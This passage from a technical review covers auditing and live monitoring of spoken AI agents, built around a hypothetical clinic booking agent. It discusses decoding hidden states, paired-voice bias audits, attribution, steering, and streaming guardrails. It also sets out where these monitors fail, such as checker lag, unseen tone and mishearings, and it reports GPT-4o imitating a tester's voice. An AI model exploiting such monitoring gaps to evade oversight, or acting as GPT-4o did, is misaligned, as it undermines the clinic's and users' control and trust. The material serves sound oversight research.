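| Speaker's emotion (7 options) | 42.1% | 22.4% |

The missing words hardly mattered for identifying news topics, because a few keywords are enough. For opinions, the decoded text was little better than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time. Billa points out that the answer can depend on a negation or an intensifier, which imperfect decoding easily loses. At this quality, decoded text might show that a call was about an appointment, but not whether the patient accepted the time offered.

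Billa's test and the recall figures come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much knowing the answer helps. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio produce written answers, so they may be more likely to form text internally than a model that only speaks. Even so, Billa's results are the better guide to what an investigator without a transcript could expect from the logit lens.

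### Training determines whether text is decodable

The SIMS experiments also tested where the internal text comes from. They compared several versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, trained with the same architecture and number of steps but from different starting points and on different data. For each version, they measured Recall@10 for the current word with the logit lens.

| Starting point | Further training data | Current word recovered |
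|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech only | 0.16% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never interleaved | 3.75% |
| Text model | One-third interleaved | 48.75% |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.06% |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.66% |
| Random numbers | Speech and text, never interleaved | 5.78% |
| Random numbers | One-third interleaved | 2.19% |

The logit lens revealed many words only when the model had first learned from text and then received a moderate share of interleaved data. It is less clear why the number of words fell sharply when that share reached five-sixths. The researchers suggest that too much interleaving leaves the model with too few examples of pure speech or pure text.

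The 0.16% result for the speech-only model means that its hidden states no longer matched the text part of the output stage, but the words could still have been there in another form. This comparison used only the logit lens, and a trained probe might have found more. Billa's results also depended on the decoder. He trained a probe to recover individual letters, and in most layers it worked much better on Qwen2-Audio than on Ultravox, whereas the logit lens worked better on Ultravox. The same kind of probe recovered at most 26% of the characters from the Whisper layers he tested, even though Whisper is a speech recogniser and can transcribe the words.

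Whether an agent emits text is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can decode text from its internal states. GSLM, an early model trained entirely on recordings, has no text tokens in its vocabulary, so the logit lens could return only sound units. An auditor would instead need a probe trained on transcribed speech. Decoding is more promising for a textless model that was built from a text model and trained on interleaved speech and text.

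MOSS-Speech fits that description. Interleaved recordings made up about 42% of the hours of audio in its training data. That is between the two shares that worked for SIMS, although those were shares of tokens, not hours. The developers also froze the text model at first, so the new speech parts had to work with hidden states that the text model could already use.

These are good reasons to expect that words can be decoded from MOSS-Speech's internal states, but there is no direct evidence yet. The main text of *MOSS-Speech* describes no attempt to decode words from the finished model. The developers compared layers in the earlier SpeechGPT 2.0-preview, but did not try to recover words there either.

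While MOSS-Speech answers aloud, a researcher could copy the hidden states from the last layer shared by its text and speech branches, send them through the text branch, and compare the result with the spoken words. This might work better than the logit lens because the text branch was trained to turn such states into text. It could still produce words that the speech branch doesn't say, so the researcher would need to measure how often the two differ.

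### Mishearings and guesses in the decoded text

When the speaker said "lime", the logit lens at one point found "line". The researchers interpret this as an error in the model's own implicit transcription, which is the kind of error an investigator would want to find. If the clinic's agent books Tuesday, and its hidden states contain "Tuesday" while the patient is saying "Thursday", the agent probably misheard her. But the decoder can also be wrong, so the investigator should try several decoders and check whether the agent's reply or its booking command fits the same mistake.

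Decoded words may also be predictions of what the caller will say next. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applied the logit lens to a full-duplex model while it listened to a user. In one example, the user said "explain their pros and cons". At "their", the decoded candidates included "pro", and at "and", they included "con" and "cons". But at "explain", the candidates were "why", "how" and "personal", none of which came next.

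This makes it risky to treat decoded text as a record of what a caller said. If a patient begins "I'd like to cancel" and then changes her mind, the hidden states might contain "appointment" even though she never said it. An investigator can rule out many such cases by aligning the decoded words with the recording, but this requires having the recording, which the hidden states were supposed to replace.

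A word can also be decodable without affecting the answer. The SIMS researchers stress that their decoders show only what information is accessible, not how the model computes it. Among their models, those with more decodable words also answered more factual questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for the current word and 0.65 for the next (1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly). Better training could improve both independently, so the correlation doesn't show that the internal text produces the answers.

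To show that a model uses its internal text, researchers have to change that text and see whether the model's answer changes. Billa erased text-related information from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, which reduced their accuracy to almost zero. This makes it more plausible that internal text matters in other speech models, but the result may not hold for models with a different design.

### When the model has the words but gives the wrong answer

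A model may answer a spoken question worse than the same question in writing, even if it hears every word correctly. Researchers call this the modality gap. The usual explanation was that speech and text occupy different regions inside the model. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that the gap was closely linked to how similar a model's hidden states are for speech and text.

Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of the Modality Gap*, examined whether similar hidden states are enough. They gave four openly released models the same questions as text and as synthetic speech, and asked for written answers. They then matched the speech positions to the text tokens and compared the layers with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

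CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K is a table of how similar each speech position's hidden state is to every other's, adjusted for the averages. L is the same table for the text. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the entries. A value of 1 means the positions have the same pattern of similarities in speech and text.

Hsu and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*. The table uses the revised results and shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with text than with speech.

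| Model | Gap on knowledge questions | Gap on reasoning puzzles | Speech and text similar in the middle layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 12.8 | Clearly |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.02 | 7.7 | Clearly |
| LLaMA-Omni | About 58.8 | About 12.1 | Broadly, with little match between specific layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.07 | 2.2 | No clear similarity |

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the hidden states for speech came to resemble those for text in the middle layers, but the later layers often failed to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. In Qwen2-Audio, the problem seems to start earlier, because the hidden states for speech and text never became very similar. The small gap between its results on spoken and written puzzles is therefore surprising, but a gap can also be small because a model does poorly on both.

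Individual errors show more directly that correct words can lead to a wrong answer. In one version of the test, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 178 puzzles correctly when they were written but incorrectly when they were spoken. The speech was transcribed correctly for 123 of them, so misheard words are unlikely to explain most of the errors. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 61 of the 178 answers, and removing silences corrected 68.

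The original paper attributed the gap to speech spreading each word over many positions, which weakens the signal at each one. The revised version is more cautious. Shortening the audio helped with only some errors, and the models may have had less practice with difficult reasoning in speech. The tests used synthetic voices and models of around 7 billion parameters, so larger models in natural conversations may behave differently.

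Finding "Thursday" in the middle layers would therefore help an investigator rule out a mishearing, but it wouldn't explain why the agent booked Tuesday, because the mistake could have arisen in a later layer.

### Who can look inside

All three decoders need the model's hidden states. The logit lens also needs the output stage, the latent lens needs hidden states for many written sentences, and probes need transcribed speech for training. A company that runs an open model can obtain all of this, as can an outside researcher with a copy of the model. Billa could not apply his decoders to Gemini, one of the models in his study, because Google offers it only through an interface.

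The clinic would face the same obstacle if it rented GPT-Live-1. OpenAI could decode the hidden states itself and give an auditor the resulting words without releasing the model. The auditor would need a way to check the decoder, such as test recordings that OpenAI had not seen.

Saving every hidden state would take a lot of space. For a model the size of MOSS-Speech, with 36 layers and 12.5 speech tokens a second, ten minutes of speech produces 7,500 hidden states in each layer. If each contains 4,096 two-byte numbers, the total across all layers is about 2.2 GB, compared with 28.8 MB for one channel of high-quality audio. An operator with a copy of the model can instead save the tokens and recalculate the hidden states when a complaint arrives.

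Updating the model can change how its layers represent words, so the operator would need to retest the decoders and probably retrain the probes. For live monitoring, the operator would have to do this before the new version handles any calls.

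## How can an auditor find what besides the words changed the answer?

Suppose two patients ring the clinic and ask for a same-day appointment in the same words. The agent books one and refuses the other. The difference could come from an accent, an angry tone, a television in the background or chance. The transcripts of their requests are identical, so they can't show which of these caused the difference.

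### Playing the same request in two voices

An auditor can investigate this without access to the model's internal states by playing the agent pairs of recordings that contain the same words but differ in voice, accent, emotion or background sound. The auditor then compares the agent's replies and tool calls within each pair. Tool calls are easier to compare than spoken replies, which can mean the same thing in different words. For example, the auditor can directly check whether two booking commands have the same date.

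Two people who read the same script differ in pitch, speed and microphone as well as accent. Software can change one property of a single recording, but may add artefacts that affect the model. A result is more convincing if it holds both for pairs of speakers and for pairs made with software. The auditor should also check whether the agent heard the words correctly. If it refuses more callers with one accent because it mishears them, the clinic needs better speech recognition. If it still refuses them when it hears them correctly, the problem is how the model treats the voice.

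In a hypothetical audit, the auditor records 200 requests in voice A and again in voice B, plays all 400 recordings to the agent, and counts the refusals.

| | Refused in voice B | Accepted in voice B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in voice A | 20 | 30 |
| Accepted in voice A | 12 | 138 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 requests for which the outcomes differ. If the voice had no effect, about half of them should fall on each side. With b for the requests refused only in voice A and c for those refused only in voice B:

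χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7

The agent refused 25% of requests in voice A and 16% in voice B, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 15). If the voice made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006).

The auditor still needs to repeat the calls, because a voice agent can answer the same recording differently each time, as Parloa found with GPT-Live-1's transcripts. Suppose the auditor plays voice A a second time and the outcome changes for 36 of the 200 requests. Most of the 42 differences between the voices could then be random. Chance would still rarely split them 30 to 12, so the overall finding stands, but the auditor couldn't say that the voice caused any particular refusal. Running each recording ten times would help show which requests to study more closely. A request that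 the agent refuses nine times in voice A and once in voice B is a better candidate than one it refuses six times in one voice and five in the other. The auditor should compare refusal rates request by request instead of treating the 4,000 runs as independent calls.

Repeats can also reveal effects that McNemar's test misses. If the 42 differences split 21 to 21, the statistic would be zero, even if voice A made refusal more likely for some requests and less likely for others. The auditor would notice this if answers differed much more often between the two voices than between repeats of the same voice.

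More runs can't make up for too few speakers. With only one speaker per accent, an audit can't separate the effect of accent from other differences between the speakers. An auditor who tests many voices also needs a stricter significance threshold, because about one comparison in 20 will have a p-value below 0.05 even when there is no effect.

Background sound can change an answer even when the model makes no random draws. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked five audio-language models yes-or-no questions about ten-second synthetic scenes, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They then altered the scenes in ways that left the correct answer the same, such as adding background noise or changing the volume. Each model changed its answer in between 9.3% and 20.1% of these cases. When the researchers changed the events so that the correct answer was different, each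 model changed its answer between 22.8% and 45.9% of the time. An audit should therefore include changes that ought to affect the answer, because an agent that refuses everyone would appear fair in a test that varies only the voice.

### Does the model use more than the words?

A model that takes in sound may still answer as though it had received only a transcript. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* with recordings of actors speaking emotionally neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotions. Models had to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. Guessing at random would give 12.5% accuracy, and always choosing the most common emotion would give 16.9%.

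| Model | Recording only | Recording and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% |

The second column is more telling because the transcript added nothing that wasn't in the recording, yet four of the five models did worse with it, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 14 points. The models often answered "neutral", which was true of the words but not of the voice.

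On clips with laughter, sighs and other sounds but no words, the models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, less than the 32.6% they would have got by always choosing the most common emotion. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models largely transcribe instead of listening, which is somewhat too strong for the better models. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% on the neutral sentences, but would have scored about 11% if its answers had no relation to the recordings. The test asked models to name an emotion, so it doesn't show whether an angry voice would change what an agent does.

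Billa compared speech models with cascades more directly. If a transcript contains everything a task requires, a speech model should give the same answers as a cascade, including the same wrong ones. He expressed what the sound adds as a difference in mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the correct answer. The surplus should be close to zero when Y is the topic of a news item, and larger when Y is whether the speaker is being sarcastic.

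The comparison is fair only if both systems contain the same text model, since two text models can disagree about the same transcript. Billa therefore paired the recogniser Whisper with the text model inside each openly released speech model. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems would agree on half the items by chance and actually agree on 87.5%, κ is (0.875 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

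| Task | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Speaker's emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

On news topics, Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so most of them came from the text model rather than from speech recognition.

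Lower agreement doesn't prove that a model makes good use of the sound. Qwen2-Audio's answers about sarcasm had almost nothing in common with its cascade's, but only 52.8% were correct, and guessing would get about 50%.

Background voices also affected the two designs differently. When babble was as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of a Whisper cascade to 5.6 points behind at classifying opinions. Patients who call from a busy street may therefore get worse answers than tests in a quiet room suggest.

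An auditor who can run the agent's text model could use a matched cascade to sort calls. Where the agent and the cascade repeatedly disagree, something other than the words may have affected the answer, though either system may also have misheard the caller. If the agent is rented and its text model is unknown, the auditor could play it the caller's words in a flat synthetic voice and compare the results.

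### Finding the part of the recording that mattered

Once a paired test shows an effect, the auditor can look for its source in the recording with attribution methods, which remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

Morais and colleagues divided each ten-second scene into 20 windows of half a second. For each question, they calculated how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no":

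m = L(yes) − L(no)

L is the score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. If the model answered "no", the researchers reversed the sign. They then silenced the windows one by one in random order, recording how much m changed at each step, and restored them in the same way. A window's Shapley value is its average effect over several orders. Averaging matters because parts of a recording can substitute for each other. If a dog barks twice, silencing one bark may change nothing while the other remains.

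To judge whether a model relied on the right sound, the researchers compared that sound's share of the attribution with its share of the recording:

D = share of attribution / share of duration

A bark that fills two of the 20 windows takes up 10% of the recording. If it receives 30% of the attribution, D is 3. The researchers called an answer grounded if D was above 1.

By this standard, 66.6% to 72.5% of each model's wrong answers were grounded. In those cases, the models seem to have picked out the relevant sounds and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The relevant sounds received similar shares of the attribution in all five models (0.26 to 0.31), although the models' accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 78.4%. However, a D slightly above 1 is weak evidence that a model relied on a sound. The researchers used only about five random orders per question and limit their claims to averages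 over thousands of questions, so a single map would be poor evidence in one patient's complaint.

The scenes contained barks, slams and similar sounds, and speech may be harder to analyze. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, found standard attribution methods generally unreliable for speech, except for masking whole words in tasks that depend on words. An auditor could therefore silence one word of a refused request at a time. If the agent accepts the request without "today", the word mattered, but the cause could be its meaning or its angry delivery. Replacing it with a calm recording of the same word would help separate the two.

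*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) masks patches of the spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment, and measures how much the probabilities of the next text token change. This can identify which frequencies affected the prediction, as well as when they occurred. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) studies translation models that first write a transcript, and estimates how much each translated word depends on the speech and on that transcript. For a text-guided agent, a similar estimate could show whether the sound still had any influence after the model had written its text.

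Asking the model which moment mattered is much less reliable. *Heard But Not Said* (2026) reports that when music models were asked for the time of a passage, most gave a fixed answer that depended on the form of the question. Four models gave mostly the same answers after the researchers shuffled the audio. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each input position, can also mislead. *Not in Sync* (2025) reports that attention in the early layers of Qwen2-Audio follows a set pattern of positions regardless of what the recording contains.

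### Present, used or open to steering

An auditor with access to hidden states can investigate what happened to a caller's tone inside the model. It helps to distinguish three claims that sound alike.

| Claim about the caller's anger | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It is present in the hidden states | A lens or probe can identify it | The model may ignore it |
| The answer depends on it | Removing or exchanging it changes the answer | The change may have disturbed other information |
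| Someone can steer the answer with it | Strengthening it changes the answer | It may have had no effect in the original call |

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies whether information about the audio is present in a model's layers. The researchers gave three models 500 recordings for each of four properties: the speaker's gender, the speaker's emotion, the language and the type of animal making a sound. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The speaker's gender is". At that point, they applied the logit lens to every layer and checked whether the correct label scored higher than the other possible labels. A layer's information score is the share of recordings for which the correct label scored highest.

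The score generally rose with layer depth for recordings that the model identified correctly, but peaked in some layer and then fell sharply for those it got wrong. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers grouped the recordings. The last layer determines the answer, so its score has to be 100% in the first group and zero in the second. The height of the earlier peak is more informative, because it shows that a layer sometimes pointed to the right label before later layers changed the answer.

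Yang and colleagues also calculated where in the model each property became readable. They averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with higher scores:

critical layer = Σ s(ℓ) · ℓ / Σ s(ℓ)

Here s(ℓ) is the amount by which layer ℓ's score exceeds 1.2 times the chance level. In Qwen2-Audio, gender had a critical layer of 24.4 and an accuracy of 86.2%, while emotion had 29.9 and 64.4%. The researchers suggest that recognising a property earlier leaves the model more layers in which to use it. This explanation is tentative, because the correlation between critical layer and accuracy was significant for only one of the three models when gender was included, and for the other two only after the researchers excluded it.

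Two further experiments tested how audio information affects the models' answers. When the researchers blocked the last position of the prompt from drawing directly on the audio, accuracy usually dropped considerably, so the models were still using the sound when they answered. In DeSTA2, adding the hidden state from an informative layer to the one five layers later improved animal recognition by a relative 16.3%. DeSTA2 had identified fewer than one animal in five on average, so the absolute gain was probably only a few percentage points.

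### Naming the features inside Qwen2-Audio

The logit lens can check only labels that an auditor thinks of in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody thought to test. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Nearly all the features are zero for any given hidden state. Each number in an ordinary hidden state often responds to several unrelated sounds, and the longer list lets the network separate them.

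Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained such networks on Qwen2-Audio with about 118,000 audio clips. Their main version made the list eight times as long as the hidden state and allowed at most 250 features to be active at once. It turns a hidden state x into features z and rebuilds it as x̂:

z = TopK(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂z

W₁, W₂ and b are numbers that the network learns, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero.

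To name a feature, the researchers first find the clips that represent it best. They score each clip by multiplying the feature's average strength by the share of tokens in which it is active, which favours clips where the sound lasts over clips with a brief burst. If the feature has a strength of 4 in a quarter of a clip's tokens and zero elsewhere, its average is 1 and the clip scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. A clip with a steady strength of 1 has the same average but scores 1 × 1 = 1.

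An audio model then writes a caption for each of the four best clips, and Llama 3, a text model, describes what the captions have in common. The method keeps the 5,000 features whose best clips resemble each other most.

Experts checked 50 randomly chosen names. They listened to each feature's best clips, wrote their own descriptions, and rated how well the automatic name fitted. The average rating was 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 when the researchers named the model's ordinary, unseparated numbers in the same way. But the experts heard the same clips that had produced the names. Their ratings show that "angry voice" describes four recordings well. They don't show that the feature is active whenever a caller is angry and inactive when nobody is, so an auditor should test a promising feature on new recordings before relying on it.

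Faisal and colleagues also changed features while the model was answering. Strengthening a feature linked to happiness turned 75% of answers for neutral speakers and 68% of those for sad speakers into "happy". Strengthening an anger feature for happy speakers produced "angry" 47% of the time. Changing the ordinary numbers instead of the features worked in 4% to 13% of cases. These figures measure steering, whereas an auditor of the clinic's agent would need to switch features off. If an anger feature is active in refused calls, rerunning the calls without it would show whether the refusals depended on it.

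### Tracing how the sound reaches the answer

Causal tracing looks for the hidden states that carry the effect of the audio. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, ran each question three times. They first used the original recording and saved the hidden states, then replaced the recording with silence, and then repeated the silent run with some of the saved hidden states put back. The recovery rate measures how much of the recording's effect returns:

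recovery = (P(patched) − P(silent)) / (P(original) − P(silent))

Suppose P, the probability of the correct answer, is 0.90 with the recording and 0.50 with silence. If restoring one layer's hidden states raises P to 0.80, that layer recovers 0.30 of the lost 0.40, or 75%.

The researchers restored only the hidden states at the positions of the written question, so the results show at which layers information from the sound reaches those positions. In two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero through the early layers, then jumped somewhere between layers 18 and 31. For emotion and gender, recovery in Voxtral, another openly released model, peaked earlier than in either family. In all five models, the last position before the answer had the strongest effect.

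The layer where a voice influences the answer differs between models, so an auditor who looked in the same layer of every model would often miss it. Live monitoring has the same problem. A check on the middle layers at Qwen2-Audio's text positions might run before the sound has had any effect there.

Chen, Huang and Lee treat silence as a neutral input, but a model may respond to silence by describing sounds, as Audio Flamingo 3 did. They also excluded questions that the model answered wrongly with the original recording, and those are often the cases an auditor cares about.

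For the clinic, the auditor could replace silence with the same request in the other voice. The agent refuses the request in voice A and accepts it in voice B, so the auditor copies hidden states from the voice A run into the voice B run. If copying the states from one layer turns the acceptance into a refusal, that layer carries the effect of the voice. The auditor can make this comparison without knowing the correct answer, as long as the two answers differ.

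### When the tone is present but has little effect

Billa argued that speech models retain pitch and loudness but hardly use them. When he erased this information, accuracy at recognising emotions fell by only 3.1 percentage points in Ultravox and by 18.0 in Qwen2-Audio. These results are difficult to interpret because emotion recognition seems easy to disrupt, whatever is erased. In a control experiment, erasing random information lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in both models, although it removed a much larger part of the hidden states.

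Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguished three possible reasons a model mistakes a question for a statement, which an auditor can't tell apart from the wrong answer alone. The intonation may have been lost before the sound reached the language model. The language model may have received the intonation but misinterpreted it. Or it may have represented the intonation correctly but given it too little weight in the answer.

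The researchers used recordings with the same words but different intonation or emotion. They trained probes on the audio-processing part of four models and applied the logit lens to the language model. Then they measured how much the sound affected the final answer by comparing the models' answers to the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with the tone described in words.

recovery = (recording − transcript alone) / (transcript with description − transcript alone)

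Each term is the share of cases, such as questions or angry sentences, that the model identifies. If a model identifies 20% of questions from the transcript, 40% from the recording and 80% when told about the intonation, recovery is (40 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 33%. The table shows the actual results for intonation and two collections of emotional speech, CREMA-D and VESUS.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
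|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Excluded (in its training data) | 59% |

In seven of the 11 combinations, the logit lens distinguished the tones well, but the answers only partly reflected the difference. The clearest case is DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, although the model answered "statement" every time. In the other four, Phi-4-multimodal lost much of the emotion before it reached the language model, Qwen2.5-Omni represented the emotions in VESUS poorly, and Audio Flamingo 3 made nearly full use of the emotions in CREMA-D.

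For three of the seven models, Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal and Audio Flamingo 3, the evidence that the hidden states carried the tone cue is weaker than it looks. The hidden states ranked questions above statements fairly well, but a probe could extract only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of the 1 bit needed to tell them apart every time. These models may have had only a faint cue, rather than a clear one that they failed to use. Peng and Nuchged also point out that a model that deliberately gives words more weight than tone would produce the same pattern.

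To test whether the neglected information could affect the answers, the researchers calculated the difference between the average hidden states for two tones, such as angry and neutral, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state h just before the answer:

h → h + α(average for angry − average for neutral)

This moved the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations tested. With Qwen2.5-Omni and CREMA-D, the share of angry recordings that the model identified rose from 36.6% to 100% when α reached 2. Copying in the hidden state from a real recording with the opposite tone had a similar effect, as did changing 33 to 102 features of a sparse autoencoder, at most 0.5% of the total.

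When the steering was strong enough, the model also labelled some neutral recordings angry, so the intervention made "angry" a more likely answer in general rather than restoring the model's normal use of tone. Steering even worked on Phi-4-multimodal, where the logit lens had found only a weak trace of emotion. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that the model already contained the right answer. If a developer promised to fix the clinic's agent this way, an auditor should test the agent with calm callers as well as angry ones.

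### Models that reply in speech

The studies by Morais, Chen and Guo, Billa, Yang, Faisal, Peng and their colleagues, and the causal tracing study, all scored written answers, mostly choices from a few labels. Some of the models, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, can speak, but the experiments didn't examine their speech. Peng and Nuchged list models that speak as an open question, partly because these models have to produce prosody as well as interpret it. For example, a caller's anger might make the agent's voice colder without changing its words.

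*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) used Shapley values to measure how much different kinds of speech token contributed when two speech-generating models were tested on whether a recording stays consistent, for example in speaker or sentiment. In Spirit-LM-Expressive, which has separate tokens for speech sounds, pitch and style, the speech sounds contributed most. Llama-Mimi uses four Mimi numbers for each frame, and the second, which carries acoustic detail, contributed most. The relevant information can therefore be in different kinds of token in different speech generators. These tests scored the models' predictions about recordings, not their replies to callers. Work on replies may be closer than it appears, since *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) cites a 2026 preprint on controlling emotion through individual neurons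 in speech-generating models.

Attribution and causal tracing need some adjustment for a textless agent because they measure the probability of one short answer, such as "yes", and a spoken refusal consists of dozens of speech tokens and can take many forms. A command to the booking system is a better target if the model itself writes it. An auditor could measure how each part of the recording, or each layer of the model, changes the probability that the agent books the appointment. The auditor could judge the tone of the spoken reply separately by listening to it.

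## How are unsafe or wrong utterances caught while the agent is speaking?

An investigation after the call can show why the clinic's agent gave a patient bad advice, but by then she may have acted on it. A live check has to find the problem and stop the speech in time.

Suppose a checker needs 0.5 seconds of speech to recognise a problem and another 0.2 seconds to choose a response. At 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, the agent says nearly two words of the problem sentence in that time (2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75). If the agent says "eight tablets" when the prescription is for two, the patient hears the wrong number before the checker can act.

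The calculation changes if the checker receives the words before the patient does:

words heard = speaking rate × (listening time + decision time − lead)

The lead is how long the checker has a piece of speech before it plays. With a lead of 0.7 seconds or more, the patient hears none of the problem. Some models provide a lead because they generate speech faster than it plays. GLM-4-Voice's text provides a lead of up to about two seconds, while Moshi's provides almost none. The operator of a model like Moshi can create a 0.7-second lead by holding back all the audio, but this delays every reply by the same amount.

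A checker can read four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Delay | What it covers | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the agent's own model | Can arrive before the speech | The words the agent is about to say | Tone, and any difference between text and speech; absent in textless generation |
| External transcript | Recogniser needs the sound first | The words of either speaker | Recognition errors, tone, sounds that aren't words |
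| Audio | Classifier needs enough sound to judge | Words, voice, tone and other sounds, if its training included them | Languages and sounds that were rare in its training |
| Internal states | Could come before the sound exists | Whatever a decoder can find | Requires access to the model; may contain words the agent never says |

Monitoring the model's internal states could in principle give the earliest warning, but in the SIMS experiments the logit lens often did not show the expected answer before the model spoke.

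A checker can't recognise "eight tablets" as an error unless it has the prescription, regardless of what type of input it reads. General safety classifiers look for content that is harmful in almost any call, such as threats or sexual remarks. To catch a wrong dose or appointment time, a clinic has to give the checker the correct value from its records.

### Checking text as it arrives

OpenAI's software kit for the Realtime API lets developers write guardrails, which are checks that run on the agent's transcript during the reply. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, they run every 100 characters by default and again when the transcript is complete. If a check fails, the kit cuts off the reply. OpenAI says the cutoff often happens before the user hears the unsafe words, because speaking text usually takes longer than generating it.

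A hundred characters is about 17 words, or nearly seven seconds of speech, so the default setting works only if the text is well ahead of the audio. A developer can shorten the interval, but the checker then evaluates smaller fragments, which can look dangerous out of context. For example, "Take eight tablets and you'll end up in hospital" is a sensible warning, but its first three words alone look like an instruction to overdose.

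Checkers built for text chatbots differ in when they judge an answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes *Stream Qwen3Guard*, which labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as soon as the chatbot generates it. *SentGuard* (2026) holds the text in a short buffer and judges it sentence by sentence. This lets the checker see the whole sentence, but a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say, so a voice agent would have to generate its speech well before playing it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a checker to estimate from a partial answer whether the likely continuations are harmful. This suits speech well because the checker can raise an alarm before the harmful words are spoken, although it will sometimes stop an answer that would have been harmless. All three methods were designed for text, so their results don't cover tone of voice or mispronounced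 words.

When a guardrail cuts off a reply, the final transcript can be lost, as it is when a caller interrupts. A clinic that wants to measure how often its guardrail is wrong should therefore save the text that triggered it.

Checking the caller's words is harder, because the Realtime API's external transcript can arrive after the agent has started to answer. In the Python version of the kit, guardrails check only the agent's output, according to OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*. To check the caller's words first, a developer can switch off automatic replies, wait for the transcript, check it, and then ask the model to respond. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a commercial version of this method. The method delays every reply until the recogniser and the checker have finished. It also fails if the recogniser mishears a harmful request, because the model still receives the original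 audio.

This method depends on a gap between the caller's turn and the agent's. GPT-Live-1 has no fixed turns, so a company can't hold back a whole reply in the same way. The company can check the transcript on its own server during the call, but the agent may already be speaking when the check finishes.

An agent's actions are easier to stop than its speech. OpenAI's kit can pause a tool call until a person or another program approves it, and the caller notices only a short wait. If the agent misstates an appointment time, the patient hears the mistake, but the clinic can still block the wrong booking.

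### OpenAI's first safeguards for speech

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the safeguards for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which used one model to process and generate sound. OpenAI mostly adapted its existing text filters. It transcribed what the user and the model said, ran its moderation classifier on both transcripts, and blocked replies in certain high-severity categories. It also blocked replies when the user's transcript contained a request for erotic or violent speech.

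In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice, a new problem that would not have appeared in a transcript. In OpenAI's example, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one as the model generates audio, and stops the output if they don't match.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. Precision falls as the problem becomes rarer, and voice imitation is rare in ordinary use, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of alarms there. The task is unusually easy for a live monitor because the correct voice is known in advance and the classifier doesn't have to understand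 the conversation.

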